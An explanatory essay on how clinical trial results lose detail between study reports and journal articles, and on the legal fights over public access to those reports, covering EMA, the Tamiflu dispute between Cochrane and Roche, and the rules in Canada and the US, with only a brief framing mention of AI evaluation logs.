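# Independent access to clinical study reports and patient-level trial data, and what it suggests for AI evaluation logs

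## What a trial records, and how much reaches the published article

A clinical trial of a drug produces records at several levels of detail. The shortest is the article in a medical journal, which is usually a few pages long and is all that most doctors see. The clinical study report is the full report of the trial, and often runs to thousands of pages with its appendices. The trial's sponsor writes it for drug regulators. The sponsor is the company or body that pays for the trial, is responsible for it and usually holds its data. For a new drug, that is usually the company that hopes to sell it. The most detailed record is the patient-level data, a dataset with a separate record for each participant.

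When *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* appeared, few people outside the regulatory agencies had heard of clinical study reports. The essay was by researchers who had spent years seeking the files on the influenza drug Tamiflu. What else an outsider can check with the full record, beyond what the published article allows, depends on who makes which choices between the clinic and publication, and on how much is lost along the way. The same question now arises for companies that build AI models, which run many of the tests of their own systems and keep the logs.

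### How a trial works

In a randomised trial, participants are assigned at random to the drug under study or to a comparison group. The comparison group may take an established drug or a placebo, which has no active ingredient. Because the groups differ at the outset only by chance, a difference at the end that is too large to be explained by chance suggests that the treatment caused it. Many trials are also blinded, meaning that participants, and usually the staff who treat them, do not know who is receiving which treatment.

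An outcome is something the trial measures to judge the treatment, such as blood pressure at week twelve or death within a year. The planners name one outcome, occasionally a few, as primary, and the trial's conclusion about the drug is based on the primary results. The other outcomes are secondary. The ranking matters because, at the usual threshold of statistical significance, a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference from placebo on any one outcome. Over twenty independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a sponsor who chose the primary outcome after seeing the results would more often than not have a significant difference to report.

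Two documents guard against this. The protocol sets out the trial's objectives, design and methods before anyone enrols. The statistical analysis plan specifies the calculations, including whose results to include and how to handle people who drop out. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on technical standards, sets the rules for both. Under its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), sponsors should define in advance the grounds for leaving a participant out of an analysis. They should also report any departure from the plan after unblinding, when they learn who took which treatment.

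A reader with the dated protocol and all its amendments can tell whether the article's primary outcome was the original one. Access to these documents has improved for the most cited trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a survey of 600 trials, found that protocols and analysis plans were available for most of them, but that immediate access to both the raw data and the analysis code was rare.

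### What a clinical study report contains

Sponsors write study reports to a common guideline, ICH E3, which dates from November 1995. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996). The guideline is still in force in Europe, where the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists it as the current version on its web page *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports*.

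A report that follows this pattern opens with a synopsis, usually no more than three pages long. The body covers the design and the reasons for it, what happened to the participants, departures from the protocol, efficacy and safety. Several of the instructions cover matters that a short article can easily omit. If the protocol named no primary outcome, the sponsor should explain how it chose one and say whether it did so before or after unblinding. The sponsor should also describe every interim look at the data, formal or informal, and include an analysis of all participants with usable data, even if it prefers an analysis of a subset.

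The appendices take up much of the length, and they fall into four groups:

- Appendix 16.1 holds the protocol and its amendments, a blank case report form, the randomisation codes and the documentation of the statistical methods. The case report form is the form on which trial staff record one patient's measurements and adverse events.
- Appendix 16.2 lists data patient by patient: who left the trial early, whom the sponsor excluded from the efficacy analysis, how each person responded, and each person's adverse events.
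- Appendix 16.3 contains completed case report forms for participants who died, had another serious adverse event or withdrew because of an adverse event.
- Appendix 16.4 contains all the individual patient data as archival listings, which only the American authorities request.

The stated aim is a report with enough individual data "to allow replication of the critical analyses" when a regulator wants to attempt it. But the text FDA issued also lets sponsors hold back some appendices until a regulator asks for them, if that regulator permits it, so even a regulator's archived copy can be incomplete.

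The length of these documents became clear only when outsiders obtained some. Doshi and Jefferson examined 78 of them, and the median report had about 450 pages of text and main tables and another 550 pages of efficacy and safety listings, according to a summary of their work in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013). A later review of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?*, drew on files for 17 trials, totalling 52,287 pages. The median was 1,825 pages and the longest was 14,569. Most of these files included the protocol, the analysis plan and anonymised listings of individual participants, but none included any completed case report forms.

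Neither set is a random sample, since nobody outside the companies and regulators can draw one. The missing forms still matter, because a listing is transcribed from them, and without them a reader cannot check whether the sponsor transcribed it correctly.

### One adverse event, from the clinic to the journal

More people handle a trial's data on harms than its data on the primary outcome. ICH defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant who has received the product, whether or not the product caused it. The event is serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Severity is a separate measure of intensity, so a mild complaint that requires a night in hospital is still a serious event.

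In a hypothetical trial, a participant faints on the stairs at home in the sixth week, breaks a collarbone and spends a night in hospital.

**The case report form.** The fall can be recorded only if the investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at that hospital, hears about it. That depends partly on whether the protocol has staff wait for participants to volunteer complaints, ask them questions or go through a checklist. The investigator writes the event into the medical notes, and the trial staff copy it to the case report form. The investigator chooses the words. "Blackout" and "fainted" are both fair descriptions, and so is "fractured collarbone", which explains the hospital stay but leaves out the faint. The investigator also judges whether the drug was the likely cause. Because of the hospital stay, the sponsor should hear of the event immediately.

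Staff at the sponsor or a contractor then translate the investigator's words into standard terms from a dictionary, most often MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. MedDRA groups its many lowest-level terms under a smaller number of preferred terms, and the choice of level affects what a reader can see. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, a 2026 study of obesity drugs, kept suicidal ideation, suicide attempt and completed suicide as three separate preferred terms because a merged count can mislead.

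Splitting one kind of event across several terms can also mislead. Suppose that 300 people take the drug and four of them faint. If the coders put two under "syncope" and two under "loss of consciousness", each term has a rate of 0.7%, although 1.3% of the patients fainted. E3 recommends grouping related events for this reason, and it also asks for the investigator's original words beside the preferred term in the patient listings. Those listings let an outsider redo the coding, which became important in the reanalysis of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents.

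To prepare the patient-level dataset, data managers query odd entries, correct errors and close the database. ICH tells sponsors not to change an investigator's entries unless the change is justified, documented and agreed with the investigator beforehand. It also tells them not to keep exclusive control of the captured data, because that would allow undetectable changes. Statisticians then apply the analysis plan. If the participant stopped taking the drug some weeks before the fall, the plan's time window may exclude the faint from the count.

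In industry trials, the company or its contractors mostly carry out these steps. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) reviewed the protocols and articles of 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contract research organisation in only one of these trials.

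**The study report.** The sponsor's statisticians and writers turn the dataset into tables. Under E3, the complete table shows every event, with the number and percentage of patients in each group and the patients' identification numbers. The shorter table in the body of the report omits the identification numbers and may leave out uncommon events, such as those affecting less than 1% of the treated group. In the example above, the split coding would keep both terms out of the shorter table, whereas a single term would have been included. Because the faint involved a hospital stay, it is also listed among the serious events, normally with a short narrative. The sponsor may shorten or omit the narrative if the event was clearly unrelated to the drug, so an earlier judgement about cause affects how much a later reader learns.

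Sponsors are also supposed to post summary results in public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The European Medical Writers Association's *News Summary July 2026* (2026) reports that the campaign group TranspariMED asked EMA for urgent action because half of all drug trial results in Europe had not been made public, although the law requires it. EMA and the national agencies replied that they would monitor postings and publish quarterly figures.

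Finally, the article's authors, who often include company employees, decide what fits in a few pages. They may list only the most common adverse events, merge several under one heading, or write that the drug was well tolerated. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, calls for reporting all adverse events, whatever their cause. It cites a review of 133 reports published in six general medical journals in 2006 and 2007. Of these, 89% mentioned adverse events, but 27% gave no information on severe ones and 48% gave none on withdrawals due to adverse events.

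The table sets out who normally holds each layer.

| Record | Who produces it | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical notes | Investigator and hospital | Investigator; monitors and inspectors may read them |
| Completed case report form | Trial staff, on the sponsor's form | Investigator and sponsor; regulators receive some |
| Patient-level dataset | Sponsor or contractor | Sponsor; some regulators |
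| Clinical study report | Sponsor | Sponsor and regulator; the public for some drugs, with parts blacked out |
| Registry entry | Sponsor | Public |
| Journal article | Authors, often with the sponsor | Public, sometimes behind a paywall |

### How much drops out

IQWiG, the German agency that assesses medicines for the statutory health system, was well placed to measure the loss because it routinely asks manufacturers for full study reports. Between 2006 and 2011, it finished 16 drug assessments that also included a search of trial registries. Wieseler and colleagues, who worked at the agency, studied the 101 trials from these assessments for which a company had supplied a full report. The trials covered nearly 70,000 patients, mostly with depression or diabetes, and industry funded all of them.

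The team drew 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, symptoms, quality of life and adverse events, from the assessments. For each outcome, they looked at the study report, any journal article and any registry report. They called an outcome complete in a document only if the document gave enough numbers for a meta-analysis, which pools results from several trials. For a count of events, that meant the number of patients affected in each group. For a measurement, it meant the size of the effect with its margin of error.

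| Outcome | Complete in the study report | Complete in an article or registry report |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes (1,080) | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths (92) | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms (215) | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life (30) | 57% | 20% |
| Serious adverse events (101) | 88% | 51% |
| Withdrawals due to adverse events (101) | 91% | 72% |
| Adverse events of special interest (321) | 84% | 27% |

Journal articles alone had complete information on 23% of the outcomes. Reporting of harms was weakest for events of special interest in each disease, such as severe hypoglycaemia in diabetes or suicidal behaviour in depression. These are the harms a prescriber might most want to know about.

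Unpublished trials explain only a small part of the gap. They account for 13% of the outcomes, and another 34% were missing even though the trial had an article or a registry report. When Wieseler and colleagues restricted the comparison to the 86 trials with some public source, the study reports were complete for 87% of outcomes and the public sources for 45%. The gap remained as publication became more common. Public sources existed for 71% of the trials with reports from 1989 to 1994 and for 93% of those from 2005 to 2010, but in the later group they were still complete for only 47% of outcomes. The study reports had improved sharply, from 39% complete before 1995 to above 90% afterwards. This improvement coincided with the introduction of E3, though the early group has only 14 trials.

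A serious weakness of the sample is that companies provided these reports voluntarily, and IQWiG received no full report for 167 of 268 trials (62%). The trials without full reports had journal articles more often (76% against 65%) and registry reports much less often (17% against 50%), so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. The registry reports also came from before the US requirements for posting results had taken hold. The study measured completeness, not whether the missing numbers would have changed anyone's opinion of a drug.

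Newer studies also find a gap in the reporting of harms, at least between the registry and the article. In trials of drugs for COVID-19, *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* found discrepancies on serious events in 72% of publications and on deaths in 59%. For knee replacement, *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* examined trials from before and after the Final Rule, which tightened US requirements for posting results. After the rule, only one registry entry omitted mortality, but 25 of 32 articles still did. The rule seems to have improved reporting in the registry, which it covered, but changed little in the articles.

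*Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* compared registry entries with published articles for eight studies of the drug MDMA, and found 13 serious events in the registry but only 9 in the articles. The four missing events all occurred in the MDMA groups: a broken collarbone, a faint, a case of cancer spreading to the central nervous system, and suicidal behaviour.

Sometimes, however, the article reports more events than the registry. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, the two sources disagreed on how many patients had non-serious events in 13 of 45 trials, and the article had the higher number in nine of those. For another 23 trials the comparison was impossible or did not apply, in some cases because categories had been merged and could no longer be separated. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies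 registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covers research in which volunteers agree to be infected, found at least 696 participants with events that were in the registry but missing from the article, and at least 257 with events that were in the article but missing from the registry. An outsider who finds a mismatch therefore needs more detailed records to explain it.

Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche (2016), in *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers*, obtained 8,716 pages from EMA on seven placebo-controlled trials of orlistat, Roche's weight-loss pill, to follow adverse events from protocol to report to article. *Reporting of harms outcomes*, a separate comparison of five orlistat trials, counted the distinct terms for serious events in each document. In one trial 11% of the terms reached the article, and in three others none did. The omitted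 events were all graded mild and unrelated to treatment, which makes the omission easier to defend, but readers of the articles could not review those gradings.

The fifth trial had 19 terms across the two documents, and 13 appeared in both. Convulsions and suicidal ideation, each in one person taking orlistat, appeared only in the study report. For the placebo group, only the report listed a case of demyelination (damage to the sheath around nerves), and only the article listed a case of encephalomyelitis (inflammation of the brain and spinal cord). These could be two patients, or one patient whose diagnosis was recorded differently in the two documents. Readers can't tell from the article, but a study report with its listings intact gives the patient's number and the investigator's original wording.

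## Legal rights to the files that drug regulators hold

Drug regulators are public bodies, so access-to-documents law can apply to the clinical study reports they hold, even if the sponsor wants to keep them private. In the European Union, Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in a member state, a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold. A 2004 regulation on medicines applied the same rules to EMA. The right covers documents that EMA has received from others, including the trial reports that a company submits when it applies to sell a drug. But EMA's policy until 2010 was to withhold those reports.

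### How a request works in the EU

The European Medicines Agency (2018) set out the procedure for requesting documents in a revision of its access policy, Policy 0043. Requesters write to the agency and identify the documents precisely enough for staff to find them. They must give their name and affiliation but need not say why they want the documents, according to *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a review of how researchers have used study reports.

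EMA then has 15 working days to grant or refuse access, and can take another 15 if the document is very long. Staff check whether one of the law's exceptions applies. If the document came from a company and the answer is not obvious, they must consult the company, which gets at least five working days to reply. EMA can release the document over the company's objection, but it first gives the company ten working days' notice, which leaves time to go to court. When an exception covers only some passages, EMA blacks those out and releases the rest.

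If EMA refuses a request, the requester can ask its executive director to reconsider. After a second refusal, the requester can sue EMA or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies but cannot force them to act. If EMA misses its deadline, the requester can treat the silence as a refusal and move to the next stage.

EMA must refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's privacy, whatever the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A researcher can therefore argue that patients' safety matters more than a sponsor's business. Another exception protects decisions that EMA has not yet made. In practice, requesters have to wait until the European Commission has ruled on the drug or the company has withdrawn its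 application.

Most disputes concern the commercial exception. A company may ask EMA to black out commercially confidential information on the grounds that disclosure would harm its business, but the law does not define the term. EMA's own definition covers anything not publicly available whose disclosure "may undermine the economic interest or competitive position" of its owner, so a sponsor can meet it with a plausible worry about competitors. The EU courts apply a stricter test. Disclosure must "specifically and actually" undermine the interest, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, so the sponsor has to point to particular passages and explain the harm.

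### The anti-obesity drugs

The request that changed EMA's policy came from the Nordic Cochrane Centre, a research group in Copenhagen that studies medical evidence. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen applied on 29 June 2007 for the reports and protocols of 15 placebo-controlled trials of two weight-loss drugs, orlistat and rimonabant (*Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency*, 2011). They wanted to adjust the results for the many missing weight measurements and to compare the protocols and unpublished results with the journal articles. EMA refused in August, and its executive director confirmed the refusal in September. The researchers complained to the Ombudsman in October.

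EMA defended its refusal for almost three years. According to the European Ombudsman's 2010 decision closing the case, EMA mainly argued that competitors could use the reports to develop the same drug or a similar one, and could learn about the sponsor's long-term plans. The researchers replied that these were late-stage trials, which follow years of laboratory and early human work, and that sponsors already send the protocols to every investigator. They added that unpublished results tend to be less favourable than published ones, so a competitor who read them would be less likely to start work on a similar drug.

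EMA also cited the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, which requires states to protect undisclosed test data from unfair commercial use. The Ombudsman noted that the treaty allows disclosure when it is necessary to protect the public or when a state takes steps to prevent unfair use. EMA had already argued that its rules did not let it choose between applicants by motive or sign confidentiality agreements with them. In January 2009 the Ombudsman found that explanation insufficient and suggested that EMA could use the treaty itself as the basis for giving the researchers private access. EMA refused again the next month, relying on the commercial exception in its own rules instead of the treaty.

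On public interest, EMA wanted evidence that disclosure would save lives, but the researchers said they could not supply it for these drugs without seeing the reports. Instead they offered evidence that companies had published biased accounts of other drugs. They also pointed out that journal articles, EMA's website and FDA's website gave different totals for the patients in the main orlistat trials. EMA replied that it did not share the job of evaluating drugs with the public.

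During the dispute, in November 2008, member states suspended the sale of rimonabant on EMA's recommendation. EMA presented this as proof that its supervision worked without outside help. Two months later EMA gave the other side an argument by approving a lower dose of orlistat for sale without a prescription while the reports of its main trials were still secret.

The Ombudsman settled the commercial question by having staff inspect the reports at EMA in October 2009. They found nothing on the drugs' composition or manufacture and no marketing or development strategy. The reports identified patients only by number, and the names of study authors and investigators appeared in separate places that EMA could easily redact. EMA had estimated the work at 300,000 to 400,000 pages. The seven orlistat studies were about 1,500 to 2,000 pages each, far fewer than that estimate suggested, but the eight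 rimonabant studies were 4,000 to 26,000 pages each, so EMA's complaint about workload had some basis.

In May 2010 the Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended that EMA release the documents or give a convincing reason not to. EMA agreed on 31 August, citing a recent judgment of the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The files arrived on 1 February 2011. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen counted 1,028 days spent waiting for replies and another 130 days of their own delays. Denmark's regulator had been quicker with a third weight-loss drug, sibutramine. It agreed to release the reports within a year and eventually supplied 14,309 pages, though without the appendices.

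Because the Ombudsman found no commercial secrets in the reports, there was no need to decide whether public health would have outweighed them.

EMA's management board adopted the new access policy on 1 December 2010. BioCentury's *EMA releases policy on document access* reported that the policy covered the dossiers that companies submit, including those already in EMA's archive, once the agency had finished the relevant procedure. Doshi and Jefferson (2016), in *Open data 5 years on*, reported that they requested study reports on Tamiflu in January 2011 and received 16 of them, unredacted, within about four months.

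### The companies go to court

In 2012 EMA received a request for three study reports on Humira, AbbVie's widely sold anti-inflammatory drug. EMA decided in January 2013 to release them, and AbbVie asked the General Court to annul the decision. InterMune brought a similar case over its drug Esbriet. A competitor had made the request in that case, according to *Interim relief granted in challenge to EMA's decision* (2013), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

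The companies' argument is stronger when the request comes from a competitor than it was in the Cochrane case. A requester's motive doesn't matter under the law, so a competitor has the same right to a report as an academic, and EMA cannot release a document on condition that it is used only for research. AbbVie initially maintained that the Humira reports were entirely confidential. As quoted in Pharmafile's *Court annuls EMA data decision*, it preferred a system in which "qualified researchers" could see confidential information without harming the company's ability to develop new drugs.

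On 25 April 2013 the President of the General Court barred EMA from releasing either company's documents until the court had ruled. The President reasoned that the question of principle was too complex to settle in an interim hearing, and that no later judgment could make a published document secret again. The orders also led EMA, on its lawyers' advice, to begin refusing other requests for trial data, as BMJ's *European drug agency's attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013) reported. Five member states, the Ombudsman and the European consumers' organisation BEUC joined the Humira case on EMA's side, according to an order of the General Court.

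The Vice-President of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the interim orders in November 2013. In the Humira case, the Vice-President held that AbbVie had to prove that releasing specific information would probably cause serious and irreparable damage. EMA still withheld the documents while the lawsuits continued, according to BioCentury's *Suits challenging EMA's transparency policy ongoing* (2013). AbbVie dropped its case in 2014, after EMA accepted a new set of redactions. The General Court never ruled on whether the original decision to release the reports was lawful.

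The settlement worried the Ombudsman, who compared the redacted reports with the originals and sent EMA 75 questions. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* gives the main justification for the redactions, which was that the text was relevant to an ongoing development programme, though none of the reports was dated later than 2007. One redacted passage described how trial staff collected, stored and shipped blood samples. Others covered how the sample size was determined and changes to the protocol and statistics, which are the details a reanalyst needs most.

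By the time EMA answered, it had given a later requester most of the hidden text. It defended the remaining redactions partly by saying that AbbVie was discussing a new dosing schedule with a regulator outside the EU. The Ombudsman accepted that a study report could reveal genuine commercial plans, but wanted EMA to obtain evidence of them rather than rely on a company's assertion. The Ombudsman added that the public interest in disclosure will generally prevail when information bears on a drug's safety or efficacy. This was the clearest official statement on the public-interest override, but it did not bind EMA or the courts.

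### The 2020 rulings

The Court of Justice first ruled on access to drug application files on 22 January 2020, in two cases dating from 2015. PTC Therapeutics wanted to stop EMA from releasing a study report that another pharmaceutical company had requested. MSD Animal Health and a related company objected to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. In both cases EMA had already redacted some passages.

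The companies asked for a general presumption of confidentiality, which lets an agency refuse a whole class of documents without examining each one. The court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, had argued for a presumption in autumn 2019 (Plesner, *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg*, 2020).

The judges disagreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a press release on both judgments, gives the main reasoning. An agency may use a general presumption of confidentiality, but no company can require it to do so. EMA could instead assess the reports individually, as it had done. A company that wants a passage kept secret must identify it, explain what the data are, and show how disclosure would foreseeably harm its business.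 It must do this before EMA decides, because the court judges the decision on what EMA knew at the time. PTC submitted witness statements only after the decision, so the court treated them as irrelevant.

PTC also argued that disclosure during the data exclusivity period would undermine EMA's future decisions on generics. During this period, makers of generic copies cannot use the original company's trial data to support their own applications. The court answered that decisions on generics would be separate, and that EMA had already completed its decision on PTC's drug when the request arrived.

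*Big Win For EMA On Transparency*, a report in the trade publication Pink Sheet, says the industry was disappointed. But the rulings do more to protect a regulator that chooses to disclose than to compel one that does not. The court left EMA the option of relying on a presumption of confidentiality, so its future leadership could try to invoke one to withhold study reports. The judges also did not weigh public health against commercial secrecy. *CJEU, C-175/18 P*, a summary by the law firm Jacobacci, explains that EMA had no duty to do so in PTC's case because the company had not shown that the commercial exception applied.

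Companies still sue, mostly over narrower points. In December 2024, Teva sued over EMA's decision to release scientific advice on the iron treatment Ferrinject without some of the redactions Teva had proposed. The court refused to suspend the decision in March 2025, and the main case was still pending at the end of that year, according to the annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency (2026). In September 2025, Mylan challenged the partial release of a periodic safety report, but it later dropped the case. Biohaven made a broader claim in December 2025, asking the court to treat an entire EMA assessment report as confidential while patent proceedings continued.

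### Canada and the United States

Canada at first left access to the health minister's discretion. Under Vanessa's Law, passed in 2014, the minister could give confidential business information to people who work to protect or promote health. Peter Doshi, one of the researchers who had requested the Tamiflu reports from EMA, asked Health Canada for trial data on human papillomavirus vaccines and two influenza drugs. The department required him to sign a confidentiality agreement, and he refused. In *Doshi v Canada* (2018), the Federal Court held that this requirement was unreasonable.

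Health Canada then adopted a general rule, in effect since March 2019, that most clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once the department reaches a final decision on the drug. Health Canada publishes this information online through its Public Release of Clinical Information scheme, and people can also request the files on older drugs. Canadian researchers therefore no longer need an official to decide that their project deserves an exception.

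In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. Doshi and Jefferson wrote in 2016 that FDA treated study reports as exempt "with little exception", and they considered EMA the only regulator in the world that routinely released them. FDA does publish its reviewers' assessments of newly approved drugs, and in 2025 it began to publish letters in which it had declined to approve a product. Those documents show how the agency reasoned, but outsiders cannot use them to recode adverse events or repeat the sponsor's analysis.

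Vaccines come under different FDA rules, which generally make safety and effectiveness data available once the agency has licensed the product. The lawsuit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine was therefore largely about how quickly FDA had to release the records. Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency sued in 2021 for the licensing file, which it estimated at about 450,000 pages. FDA proposed to process 500 pages a month, which would have taken 75 years. In January 2022, a federal judge in Texas ordered 55,000 pages a month, enough to finish in less than a year.

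EMA has published parts of the same vaccine's file without a court order. In 2025 it posted 116 documents about Pfizer's vaccine and 93 about Moderna's on its website, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Communication and stakeholders*. These include data on residual DNA and some of the manufacturing-quality and laboratory sections.

### The queue

EMA now rarely refuses a request for a document it holds. Of the requests it closed in 2025, it granted 309 in full or in part and refused 14, 10 of them on commercial grounds and none for privacy. Another 152 were closed for other reasons, usually because the requester withdrew or did not clarify the request, or because EMA did not have the document. These figures cover every kind of document, not only study reports, so they do not show how often EMA refuses requests for trial data.

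Most of the delay comes before staff start work on a request. EMA received 732 requests in 2025 and closed 475. At the end of the year, 65 requests were in progress and staff had not started on another 421. At that pace, the unstarted requests alone would take more than ten months to clear, even if no new ones arrived, although the policy still sets a deadline of 15 working days.

Doshi and Jefferson tracked 12 requests they filed with EMA between 2011 and 2015, when the agency received far fewer requests. EMA initially refused four and reversed three of those refusals on appeal. The nine requests finished by June 2015 took a median of 43 weeks, and the slowest took 186. EMA also began to split its releases into smaller batches. One request, for reports on two vaccines and an antiviral, had produced 22 batches averaging 289 pages, and the researchers had to reassemble reports from several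 files. They had 15 working days after each batch to contest its redactions, a deadline they found hard to meet.

These two requesters were unusually persistent, so their experiences may not represent those of everyone who applied, but they are not isolated cases. *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* describes a February 2020 request for experts' declarations of interests rather than trial data. The first documents arrived in November 2022, and the requesters attributed about four months of that wait to a job change on their side.

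Since 2018, EMA has declined to process requests from outside the EU, saying that their number was interfering with its main work. Doshi, who was based in Baltimore, would now need a colleague in the EU to file for him.

Companies are the heaviest users of the system. The European Medicines Agency publishes a breakdown by the affiliation that requesters give:

| Requester | Requests received, 2025 | Pages released, 2025 |
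|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical industry | 336 | 68,333 |
| Academia and research institutes | 137 | 19,895 |
| Consultants | 86 | 48,697 |
| Lawyers | 65 | 18,734 |
| Patients or consumers | 47 | 11,395 |
| Healthcare professionals | 29 | 30,395 |
| Media | 11 | 4,282 |
| All others | 21 | 5,999 |

The industry's real share is probably larger than the figure in its own row, because most of the consultants and lawyers also work for drug companies, according to *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*. Together the three groups made two-thirds of the requests and received about two-thirds of the pages. Some companies fought in court to keep their reports from competitors, but the industry regularly uses the same law to obtain documents, and researchers wait in the same queue. Academic requesters received 19,895 pages in total in 2025, fewer than the 20,793 pages that Doshi and Jefferson had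 received a decade earlier from a single request for three study reports on Humira.

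## The Tamiflu dispute between Cochrane and Roche

Tamiflu is Roche's brand name for oseltamivir, a drug for treating and preventing influenza. It blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that new virus particles use to leave an infected cell. The FDA approved it in 1999. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sells a similar drug, zanamivir (Relenza), which has to be inhaled. Patients can swallow Tamiflu, so governments saw it as the main drug for the first months of a pandemic, before a vaccine was ready. By 2009 the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth, according to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*.

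Shortening an illness by a day would hardly justify that expense, but the stockpiles made sense if the drug also prevented pneumonia, hospital admissions and deaths. Several official bodies said it did. The US Department of Health and Human Services expected it to reduce admissions and save lives. EMA, the Australian regulator and the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on influenza all expected fewer complications.

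Most, and perhaps all, of these claims were based on one article. In 2003 Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s and concluded that oseltamivir reduced both complications and hospital admissions. Roche funded the analysis, and its own staff and consultants carried it out. Eight of the ten trials were unpublished, so doctors could read about them only in Kaiser's brief summary.

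The FDA had the same trials and had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications. It required Roche to state this on the label, and in April 2000 it cited the company for claiming otherwise. But it never challenged the much larger claims that other parts of the US government made about the drug. US officials therefore held incompatible views of the same ten trials, and outsiders could not tell which was right.

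### The request and Roche's promise

Cochrane is an international network of researchers who review the evidence on treatments. One of its teams had been reviewing the neuraminidase drugs since 1998, and its 2005 update included the eight unpublished trials, relying on Kaiser's summary. In 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, a Japanese paediatrician wrote to ask how the team could have relied on trials it had never seen. Cochrane requires its review teams to answer readers' comments, and the team had no good answer to this one.

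Jefferson, one of the reviewers, later described what happened next in a blog post. The team asked two of Roche's consultants for the data, and they referred the team to Roche. Roche offered the data under an agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep secret everything they received and the existence of the agreement itself. They refused, because a Cochrane review has to explain where its data come from.

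In December 2009 the team published an updated review in BMJ that challenged the claim about complications. BMJ and the British broadcaster Channel 4 had also begun covering the story. On 8 December Roche promised in BMJ to put full study reports for the ten trials on a password-protected site "within the coming days", for doctors and scientists doing legitimate analyses.

Roche then supplied about 3,200 pages, which contained only the first part of each report. The missing parts included the trial protocols and the full history of their amendments. The reviewers did not notice the omission at once, and Roche later pointed out that they had seemed satisfied in March 2010. The mistake was easy to make because few people outside the regulators and companies had ever seen a complete study report.

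### Roche's reasons

Roche gave several reasons for withholding the rest. The main record of them is the reviewers' account, which quotes the company's letters and includes a reply to each reason.

In October 2009 Roche said it had already given its study reports to an independent group of influenza experts for a similar analysis, and that a second analysis might conflict with theirs. This was a weak reason, since two teams can analyse the same trials without interfering with each other, and any disagreement between them would have been informative.

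Roche's argument about confidentiality was stronger. In August 2010 the company wrote that it had already shared more data than it normally did without a signed agreement, and as much as patient confidentiality, data exclusivity and intellectual property allowed. Contracts are a common condition of sharing medical data, and the appendices to a study report contain details of individual patients. But a protocol contains no patient records, and Roche could have anonymised the listings. EMA later sent the reviewers reports with few redactions, and they found nothing commercially sensitive in them.

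Roche also doubted that the reviewers would treat it fairly. It complained that the first requests had come from journalists, that the reviewers copied journalists into their emails, and that one reviewer had made incorrect statements about Tamiflu to an official inquiry. It also questioned the rigour of the reviewers' earlier articles. The reviewers replied that the press had a legitimate interest in a drug that governments had bought for whole populations. They asked Roche to identify the incorrect statements, and by their account it never did.

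A company has some reason to worry that a hostile analyst will search thousands of pages for an unflattering result. One remedy is to make analysts publish their plan before they see the data. In August 2010 Roche asked the Cochrane reviewers to do this. They considered the request reasonable and sent Roche their published protocol in December. In January 2011 Roche replied that the reviewers already had all the data they required.

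Roche's last argument was that the Cochrane reviewers did not need more data. It said that many of the other trials they had requested were studies of how healthy volunteers absorb the drug, and would add little to a meta-analysis. Others had appeared in journals or as summaries on Roche's website. In April 2011 the company added that assessing a medicine in detail was a job for regulators, who had done this for Tamiflu and were still doing it.

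### From partial files to the full set

EMA's files on Tamiflu were incomplete. The 16 reports it sent the Cochrane team in 2011 were all it had. For at least 15 trials, Roche had never given EMA the full report, apparently because EMA had not asked for it. Roche stated in January 2012 that it had "made full clinical study data available" to health authorities. That may be true in the sense that a regulator could have had the reports on request, but the gaps in EMA's files weaken the argument that outsiders could leave the checking to regulators.

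Even in partial reports, the reviewers found serious adverse events in trials whose journal articles had reported none, and information about the placebos that was missing from the articles. Their list of trials on the two drugs grew from 26 to 123, most of them sponsored by Roche. They published a new version of the review in 2012, based on regulatory documents, and stopped accepting journal articles as evidence for it.

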